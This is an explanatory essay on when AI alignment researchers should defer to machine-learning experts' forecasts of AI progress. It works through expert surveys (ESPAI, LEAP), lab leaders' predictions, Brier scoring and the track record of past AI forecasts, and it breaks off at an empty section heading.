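# When alignment researchers should defer to mainstream machine-learning opinion on AI progress

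## What does it mean to defer to machine-learning researchers about AI progress?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, including systems far more capable than any that exist now. They need some idea of what the best AI systems will be able to do and when, because a safeguard does little good if it is developed after the dangerous system. Their forecasts often differ from those of most machine-learning (ML) researchers, the much larger group who study programs that learn from data. When the two groups disagree, an alignment researcher has to decide how much weight to give the majority's opinion.

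At the start of 2027, a researcher is considering two projects. One would take two years and produce better tools for monitoring the AI agents that companies already run. The other would take ten years and, if it works, produce a mathematical theory of what it means for a system to have goals. She thinks there is about a 50% chance that machines will outperform human workers at every task by 2031. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, whose combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2047.

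Suppose for simplicity that a project has value only if she finishes it before such machines arrive. If finished in time, the monitoring tools are worth 1 and the theory 3. Her own forecast gives a 75% chance that the machines arrive after 2028 and a 15% chance that they arrive after 2036. The tools then have an expected value of 0.75 and the theory 0.45, so she should build the tools. The survey's figures (10% by 2027, 50% by 2047) imply roughly 90% and 70% for the same two dates. On those figures, the tools have an expected value of 0.9 and the theory 2.1, so she should work on the theory instead.

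John Wentworth disputes that forecasts matter this much. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), he argues that it takes about 18 months to turn the best current alignment idea into something deployed. Unless AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area) is closer than that, he thinks researchers should be improving the foundations anyway, and whether it is 10 or 100 years away makes little difference. Daniel Paleka replied in a comment that the date is correlated with something that does matter for research, namely whether the first dangerous systems will resemble current ones. Wentworth agreed that this was highly relevant but thought people should ask about it directly.

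Vladimir Nesov raises another objection to the simplification in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), pointing out that a half-finished theory could still help future AI researchers decide what to work on. In the example, the theory becomes the better choice, even on the researcher's own forecast, if the unfinished version is worth more than about 0.35. A commenter on Nesov's post guessed that short timelines make such work a tenth as useful. The unfinished theory would then be worth 0.3, and the tools would remain the slightly better choice.

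So the forecast is often, but not always, decisive. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives some clearer examples. Outreach to high-school students is useful mostly if AGI is a decade or more away, while detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if AGI is close.

### Deferring, and deferring a little

Deferring means changing a belief because of what someone else believes, without having checked their reasons. If the researcher is convinced by an ML colleague's argument that training data will run short, she has learned something, but she hasn't deferred. She also hasn't deferred if her manager assigns her the ten-year project and she takes it on while still expecting the machines to arrive in 2031, because she is following an instruction without changing her belief.

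Deference comes in degrees. A simple way to write this down is

new probability = (1 − w) × own probability + w × their probability,

where w is the weight she gives to the other party. With w = 1 she adopts the survey's number outright. With w = 0 she notes the disagreement and doesn't move, though she may well go looking for what the others know that she doesn't. Anything in between moves her part of the way.

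Deferring only partially can be enough to change which project a researcher should work on. In the example, the theory becomes the better bet once its chance of being ready in time is more than a third of the tools' chance. When the survey's weight w is 0.2, the theory's chance is 26% and the tools' is 78%, a ratio of exactly one third. A researcher who gives the survey slightly more than a fifth of the weight should therefore switch to the theory, even though she still thinks the survey is mostly wrong.

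### Why a survey is not an outside view

People often call this kind of deference "taking the outside view", a phrase from psychology, where it had a narrower meaning. An inside view is a forecast built from a model of how the particular case works. An outside view is a forecast built from how often, or how fast, things happened in a class of similar past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. A glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community writes, gives the example of a project due in 30 days. Someone who can do 20% of the work per day would expect, on the inside view, to finish in five days. But if they finished all their earlier projects just before the deadline, the outside view is that this one will take the full 30 days. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which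 bases predictions on plans and scenarios and neglects the statistics of the past.

By 2021, people were using "outside view" much more broadly. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed the things he had heard people call an outside view. They included using reference classes, extending a trend line, averaging the results of several methods, nudging an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Deferring to a large group, such as the respondents to an expert survey, also counted as an outside view, while deferring to a few trusted people counted as an inside view. Ajeya Cotra's well-known forecast of AI from trends in computing power appeared on his lists of both outside and inside views.

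Kokotajlo thought the term "outside view" was vague and that it gave undeserved credibility to other methods by grouping them with reference-class forecasting, which has earned some respect. He estimated that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class at all. He proposed that people drop both "outside view" and "inside view" and say which method they were using, as in "I'm deferring to the markets on this one".

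Some readers thought this went too far. One reviewer found the distinction very useful in practice and argued that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy". The reviewer preferred to ask people what they mean instead. Another reader kept using both terms to mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice very sensible but stood by the stronger version.

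He seems clearly right about deference, whatever one thinks of the ban. A survey median summarizes what people believe, however they came to believe it. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Katja Grace, 2015) describes a discrepancy in researchers' answers. In polls of the time, researchers predicted human-level AI in thirty or forty years. But when the economist Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years, they typically said five or ten percent of the remaining distance, with little sign of acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

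Grace offered nine possible explanations, including that Hanson had asked very few people and that both sets of answers might be meaningless. Another was that people tend to take an inside view when asked about dates and an outside view when asked about past progress. If that is right, a researcher who defers to the survey median is adopting the average of many inside views. That may still be a good idea, since averaging cancels some errors. But the case for it has to rest on who the respondents are and how many there are, not on the track record of reference classes.

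### Whose opinion?

At least four groups are candidates for deference.

Surveys measure mainstream ML opinion as the spread of views among people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading venues the year before, about 20,000 people, and 15% replied. The respondents were working researchers, mostly not the famous ones who give interviews, and the median respondent had worked in their area for five years. Grace and colleagues describe them as experts in AI research but not in AI forecasting.

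Staff at the leading AI companies may see results months before anyone publishes them, and may also have a financial stake in the outcome. Their opinions are hard to measure separately, and their chief executives' public statements are a poor substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts since 2025, and 20 of its 76 industry experts work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute found that the median expert on its panel expected much less progress than the heads of such companies did.

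Superforecasters are people who scored high for accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. LEAP has 60 of them. Most have no special knowledge of AI, so the reason to listen to them is their record on other subjects. Forecasting studies contrast them with domain experts, whom the organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject.

The AI safety community consists of people who work on studying or reducing severe risks from advanced AI, and the forecasters who write for them. Its boundaries are unclear. The researcher in the example belongs to it, so if she defers to this group, she is deferring to people who have probably read the same things she has.

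The groups overlap a good deal, so the contrast "the experts think 2047, the safety people think 2031" is cruder than it sounds. Neel Nanda, who tries to reverse-engineer neural networks at Google DeepMind, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, are among the respondents who let Grace and colleagues thank them by name. Nanda counts as a published ML author, a member of lab staff and part of the safety community. LEAP's policy experts include people from Epoch AI and GovAI, two organisations whose work the safety community reads closely.

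The choice of experts may also matter less than one would guess. In LEAP's first three rounds, the institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Only 32 showed significant differences, close to what chance would produce, and most of the disagreement was within the groups.

### Which claim?

The subject of the claim probably matters more. "AI progress" covers at least four kinds of claim, and a sensible person might defer on some but not others.

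The most ordinary kind of deference to machine-learning researchers is about how training methods behave, such as whether a technique that works on a small model will still work on one a hundred times larger. Someone who has run such experiments knows things that an outsider doesn't, and an outsider who doubts the answer can often run a test. People defer to specialists on this sort of question in every science.

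Predicting next year's benchmark scores is also close to the daily work of ML researchers, though anyone can extrapolate from past scores. The actual scores come out within months, so it soon becomes clear who was worth listening to.

The date of human-level AI is different, because nobody has yet had the chance to be right about it. Surveys also define human-level AI differently. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". The LEAP panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a human. The panel also forecast when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which is a slightly different question from when AGI will exist.

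AI's effects on the economy depend on how fast firms change what they do, and ML researchers have no particular authority on that subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps can be long. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may well spread faster, since software doesn't require rewiring factories. Still, as Sarma and colleagues note, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

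People who run forecasting panels already ask these questions separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one panel's forecasts for a benchmark of software tasks, the date of AGI and the effect of AI on society by 2040. The median expert thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and put AGI at 2050. Someone who agreed with the panel about the benchmark could still think its AGI date was much too late.

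The researcher's choice between her two projects depends on when very capable systems will arrive. She can accept everything ML researchers tell her about training methods, and everything economists tell her about jobs, and still have no answer to that question.

### Scoring a forecast

One reason to defer to someone is that they have been right before. Checking this takes care when their forecasts are probabilities, because a single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. Someone who gave an event a 70% chance was not necessarily wrong if it didn't happen.

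The usual measure is the Brier score. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, take the gap between that and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose the researcher makes three forecasts for the end of 2027:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system passes a certain coding benchmark | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
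| A new training method works on much larger models | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| National productivity growth exceeds 4% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Her score is 0.54 divided by 3, or 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 she would have scored by always answering 50%. Nearly all of her penalty comes from one confident miss. A more cautious forecaster who said 60%, 40% and 40% would have scored 0.16 and beaten her.

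Over many forecasts, though, timidity worsens a forecaster's score. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but announces q should expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so the best policy is to announce what one believes.

Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Three forecasts are too few to tell whether someone is well calibrated. Calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. If half the questions in a tournament come out "yes", someone who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are useless and get a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Someone who says only 90% or 10%, and is right nine times in ten, is just as well calibrated and scores 0.09.

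Forecasts of distant dates can be scored early because they imply probabilities for nearer ones. The researcher's forecast gives a 25% chance that machines will outdo people at every task by the end of 2028, and the survey's gives roughly 10%. If 2028 ends without such machines, she scores 0.0625 on that question and the survey 0.01, where lower is better. If they do arrive, she scores 0.5625 and the survey 0.81. One such result is little evidence of which forecast was more reasonable, and her two-year project will be long finished by the time several more questions can be scored.

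## What do machine-learning researchers expect?

The 2047 date comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace has led four times for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The survey is probably the best available measure of mainstream ML opinion. But the date depends on choices about what to ask and how to combine the answers, and other reasonable choices give dates decades away.

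### How thousands of answers become one date

Grace and colleagues gave each of the 2,778 people who answered their October 2023 survey a random subset of the questions. A total of 1,714 people gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and around 250 gave forecasts for each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry.

Each respondent's forecast consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability, which might be a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs to estimate that person's probability for every other year. They then averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

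In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The last two surveys were little more than a year apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date became one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later.

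Older surveys suggest that the expected date has not moved steadily closer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050. Comparison with later surveys is loose because they polled different people, but expert forecasts in 2023 were roughly back where they had been ten years earlier, after a period of later predicted dates.

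Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published them since, so anyone who defers to the ESPAI today is relying on what researchers thought three years ago.

### The answer depends on the question

Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the matching years. They gave the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and asked for the matching probabilities. Someone with a settled view should produce the same curve either way, but the people who supplied years put the 50% date 17 years away, and the people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern.

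A larger discrepancy appears when the question is about jobs. Grace and colleagues asked another 774 people about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is the same standard applied to tasks. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two should arrive at nearly the same time. But the respondents gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for HLMI.

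Nobody knows why respondents expected full automation to come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but that can't explain the gap, because both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues point to two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before dating full automation, respondents had to date the automation of four particular jobs, including surgeon, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have led them to give a later date for full automation.

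Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, used the raw answers to merge the two questions into one forecast. He also replaced the average probability for each year with the median. If three respondents give HLMI a 2%, 3% and 70% chance by some year, the average is 25% and the median is 3%, so the choice matters when a few people are far more confident than the rest. His forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI in 2073. He is moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement, but has very little confidence that using the median is.

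| Version of the 2023 forecast | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| HLMI, from people who supplied years | 2040 |
| HLMI, both groups combined | 2047 |
| HLMI, from people who supplied probabilities | 2057 |
| HLMI and full automation merged by Adamczewski | 2073 |
| Full automation of labor | 2116 |

There is no single expert forecast. Adamczewski found that journalists and researchers quote the HLMI date far more often than the date for full automation, although Grace and colleagues gave both results equal prominence. He recommends replacing the single year with two points on the probability curve. In his analysis, full automation of tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103.

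Some results are more robust than the dates. Even the people who supplied probabilities gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years both groups together had given in 2022, so the shift towards earlier dates doesn't depend on the wording. Grace and colleagues also repeated Robin Hanson's exercise of asking researchers how far their own subfields had come. Hanson's few answers had implied centuries of further work, but in 2023 the median extrapolation reached human-level performance in 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked for HLMI directly.

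Both forecasts support the theory, so the choice of headline matters less than one might expect for the researcher choosing between monitoring tools and a theory of goals. On the HLMI figures, she should switch to the theory once she gives the survey more than 20% of the weight. The forecast for full automation doesn't reach 10% until 2037, and on those figures the threshold falls to about 15%. The wording effects should lower the weight she gives the survey. If people's answers move by 17 years when someone turns the question around, they probably never had a firm belief about the date.

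### Who answered, and were they guessing?

Critics of the survey have mostly worried that the researchers who responded were unrepresentative. When Grace (2024) posted the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* online, one commenter was sceptical of any survey with a 15% response rate. The commenter suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI had ignored the invitation and would have given different answers.

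Grace replies that the ESPAI's 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it also found that larger mailings get lower response rates, and that a survey sent to more than 20,000 people should expect about 10%. She compares the ESPAI with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was about 50% larger but had a response rate of 4%. By her account, O'Donovan and colleagues didn't make clear how they chose whom to invite, reported no attempt to measure non-response bias, and excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but these are the right things to compare.

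On bias, the AI Impacts FAQ notes that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. The team also paid respondents around $50 each so that people without strong feelings would have a reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so it is unlikely that many quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, both overall and among respondents who had barely thought about the subject before.

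This is a good defence of the 5% figure, which most critics were attacking, but it is less informative about dates. The most relevant evidence on dates is that people who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner. Correcting for that would make the forecast date slightly earlier. A large bias in either direction seems unlikely, but 85% of the people invited did not respond, and no check on the 15% who did can rule it out.

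The objection that respondents are only guessing is harder to answer, and Grace mostly accepts it. She writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and that people should treat them as rough estimates. But she argues that guesses are unavoidable, because anyone who decides whether to rush or regulate a technology relies on some view of the future. She adds that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

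Grace's argument is persuasive when the alternative to the survey is an unstated guess. The researcher in the example has stated her own forecast and may have thought about it for years. The argument gives her a reason to look at the survey, but it doesn't show whether she should prefer it to her own forecast.

### A second panel, in 2026

The LEAP panel has more recent figures, but it measures mainstream ML opinion only indirectly. Unlike the ESPAI's respondents, its members were chosen for their standing, and fewer than a quarter of the experts at its launch were computer scientists. This may not matter much, because answers did not differ systematically between professions.

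Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. Its definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then the year this would happen, assuming it does.

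The median expert gave an 80% probability that it would happen and, if it does, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80%, and put the year at 2047.

People often drop the assumption when they quote these dates. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the date with a 50% chance in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the median probability and the median year may come from different people. Panelists who expect their colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI has arrived would also give a later year than the one in which they expect AGI.

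The institute had not asked for AGI dates before, so it can't tell whether those forecasts have changed. It did repeat a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, but about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than a point.

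### The 23% that wasn't a probability

In LEAP's first wave, experts forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The report on it gave their average answer as a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match the "rapid" scenario. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed that nobody had asked the experts for that probability, and the blogger titotal worked through the consequences.

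Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because some people are easily impressed. She should then expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose "rapid". That is also her best answer under the squared-error rule the institute used for scoring. Under an absolute-error rule, her best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress, and nobody can calculate that probability from her answer without knowing how she expects the panel to choose in each case.

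It is also doubtful that many panelists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The answers probably mix predicted shares with ordinary probabilities.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its staff defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a forecast of the panel's verdict can be scored. They also said that the report's main findings rested on plenty of other evidence, which titotal accepted. But titotal thought they should have asked for the plain probability as well, and it is hard to see what they would have lost by doing so. Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario included robots that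 can unload a dishwasher in some homes, so panelists may have assumed a good deal of progress before they started.

### The heads of the laboratories

The people who run AI companies give much earlier dates. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives his estimate from earlier that year as three to five years, though other outlets report different figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years.

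Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, sees a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By this he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI" three to six years after that. It would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories.

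Hassabis and Legg both give 2028 as a date for AGI, but they define AGI differently. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. That seems much closer to what Legg calls full AGI, which Legg would expect between about 2031 and 2034. Their forecasts for a similar system therefore differ by several years, even though they co-founded the same company and have access to much the same evidence.

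Differing definitions explain part of the gap between the laboratories and the surveys. HLMI includes physical work, which none of these company definitions clearly requires, and Legg's minimal AGI sets a much lower bar than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because a machine that could repeat Einstein's work would surely be good at most desk jobs, and Hassabis expects one about twenty years before the median LEAP expert expects AGI. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that much of the disagreement in the field comes from definitions, but that a lot remains when people agree on the definition and look at the same data.

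The company heads have products to sell and investors to please, which could be a reason to discount their forecasts, but they also see unreleased models. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found them only slightly too optimistic about the previous 18 months, while the experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

### Is there a consensus?

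Machine-learning researchers don't agree on a date. Adamczewski merged the two ESPAI questions and calculated how far apart the respondents were. A quarter of them gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it a chance above 60%. For full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The average of those answers falls between the clusters, so anyone who defers to it is adopting a view that few respondents hold.

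The published charts can hide how much respondents disagree. The ESPAI's forecast for HLMI has a narrower confidence band in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this only reflects the larger sample. With more respondents, the survey estimates the average answer more precisely, even though their answers are no closer to one another.

When Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. Few people who publish in the field seem to think HLMI is either impossible or certain in that time.

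That range is wide enough to include the views of much of the AI safety community. Among respondents who gave years, at least 15% put the even-odds date for HLMI at 2030 or earlier. Among those who gave probabilities, at least 15% put the chance of HLMI by 2033 at 50% or higher. A researcher who expects HLMI by 2031 is in the minority, but some mainstream ML researchers already held that view in 2023.

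## How accurate have machine-learning experts and professional forecasters been?

Nobody can fully score a forecast of HLMI for 2047 yet, but researchers who answered the ESPAI also forecast nearer milestones, such as when AI would write a good school essay or fold laundry, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Since 2021, machine-learning experts and professional forecasters have also answered some of the same questions about AI, so we can compare them.

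### The milestones of 2016

The first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) took place in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the dates that 352 researchers gave for 32 milestones and for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to.

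Levermore (2023) scored the milestone forecasts six and a half years later. He allowed the labs a year to build each system, so he used the probabilities that respondents had given for the first five and a half years. Those probabilities added up to about 9 expected milestones, and he judged that AI had reached 10. The experts' Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

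Levermore then checked whether the experts would have scored better if they had predicted earlier or later dates. Putting every milestone 1.5 times as far away worsened the score to about 0.27, and bringing every milestone closer by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. Shifting the dates by a factor of 1.2 in either direction worsened it less. He concluded that the experts had been pretty accurate overall.

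The score is less impressive than it looks, because someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, with no idea which would come first, would have scored 0.22. Most of the experts' accuracy therefore came from predicting how many milestones would be met. To test whether they also knew the order, Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, and the score worsened to 0.31. But he shuffled only once. The average over all possible shuffles, under his scoring method, is about 0.27, so the experts still did better, but by a smaller margin.

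His method was also hard on the experts. They had estimated the years by which each milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and Levermore used the highest of these probabilities whose year had passed. A milestone with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten therefore counted as a 10% forecast until the ten years had passed. Six of the ten milestones that were reached counted as 10% forecasts, and those six account for about 70% of the total penalty.

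The count of ten is also uncertain. Levermore's 90% interval ran from 7 to 15, and if the true number was 15, the experts were much too cautious. He counted only what labs had made public. He also judged that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would get high marks, which was debatable three months after ChatGPT came out. And he scored only the respondents who had estimated years rather than probabilities. Those who had estimated probabilities were often more cautious. They gave AI a 27.5% chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, compared with 50% from those who had estimated years.

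### What has happened since

More of the dates predicted in 2016 have now passed, and AI has reached some milestones long before the predicted year. The years in this table combine the answers of both groups of respondents.

| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance, as forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Writing simple Python algorithms from a description and examples | 2024 | Reached by February 2023, in Levermore's judgement |
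| Writing a history essay that gets high marks at high school | 2026 | Probably reached in 2023 |
| Matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Beating the best human players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not reached by February 2023 |

The evidence for the essay is that OpenAI's GPT-4 earned the top grade on the American history exam that US high-school students take for college credit, which includes essays. It did so in March 2023, about three years before the predicted date.

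The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, hard enough that many entrants score close to zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student scored 90. The model used far more computing than a short exam would allow, but that difference doesn't excuse a forecast that was wrong by 25 years.

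The laundry forecast, by contrast, was too early. In October 2024, almost three years after the predicted date, the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them, but it was still slow. The Angry Birds forecast may have failed because leading labs have little reason to spend money on the game. Respondents were asked what labs could do if they chose to, but Levermore could count only what labs had done.

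Later surveys added tasks closer to software and AI research. In 2023, respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model on its own, both of which coding agents can do today.

The forecast for replicating a published machine-learning paper, which respondents expected AI to do within roughly a decade, is harder to judge. In April 2025 OpenAI released PaperBench, which tests how well agents can reproduce recent papers without the original code. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, and OpenAI's o1 model scored 27%. Agents have become much more capable since, so they may well have passed the human score. If so, the forecast date was also several years too late.

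Respondents also seem to have been unsure what AI could already do. Grace and colleagues kept the old milestones in the later surveys whether or not they thought AI had reached them. In October 2023, the combined forecast still placed writing simple Python code in the future, eight months after Levermore had counted that milestone as met. Either many respondents hadn't kept up with work outside their own area, or they read the milestone more strictly than he did.

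### MATH and MMLU

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, began a more formal test in August 2021. He hired professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores that AI systems would achieve on four benchmarks each June until 2025. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) calls MATH and MMLU the most notable of the four. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

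| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The MATH miss was partly bad luck, because Google published the record score, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. In the forecasters' defense, the average payout was also only about $80 per benchmark over the four years, and the website limited how wide a range they could give.

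But better conditions didn't help much. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026, with no limit on the ranges it could give. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that 2026 forecast.

Steinhardt suspected that machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, though he had no written forecasts from them to score. He had been surprised that the hired forecasters expected MATH scores above 50% by 2025, and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

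In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for the following year. The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, although they had an extra month and could have read his published reasoning. At one point their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, but he estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given 74.2%.

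He also compared the AI experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), who had forecast 2024 scores on the same two benchmarks. The 2024 results were not yet known, so he used the 2023 Metaculus forecast as a stand-in. A forecaster should leave a 5% chance of a score above their 95th percentile. The Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile on MATH and a 50% chance on MMLU. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. Both groups looked overconfident, and the superforecasters more so.

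Much of this gap may have come down to who knew about recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. The experts probably knew about Minerva when they made their forecasts. One participant in both contests wrote that they skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. A survey of published researchers will mostly miss private information like this.

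The evidence does not establish Sarma and colleagues' claim that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second of the two years. The researchers in the first year had been speaking informally in hallways, while those in the second were different people making written predictions for small rewards. Steinhardt attributes the difference partly to effort, and says that experts who volunteer forecasts may also be better than those who don't. These explanations matter for surveys such as the ESPAI, which pays people for taking part rather than for accuracy.

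### The persuasion tournament

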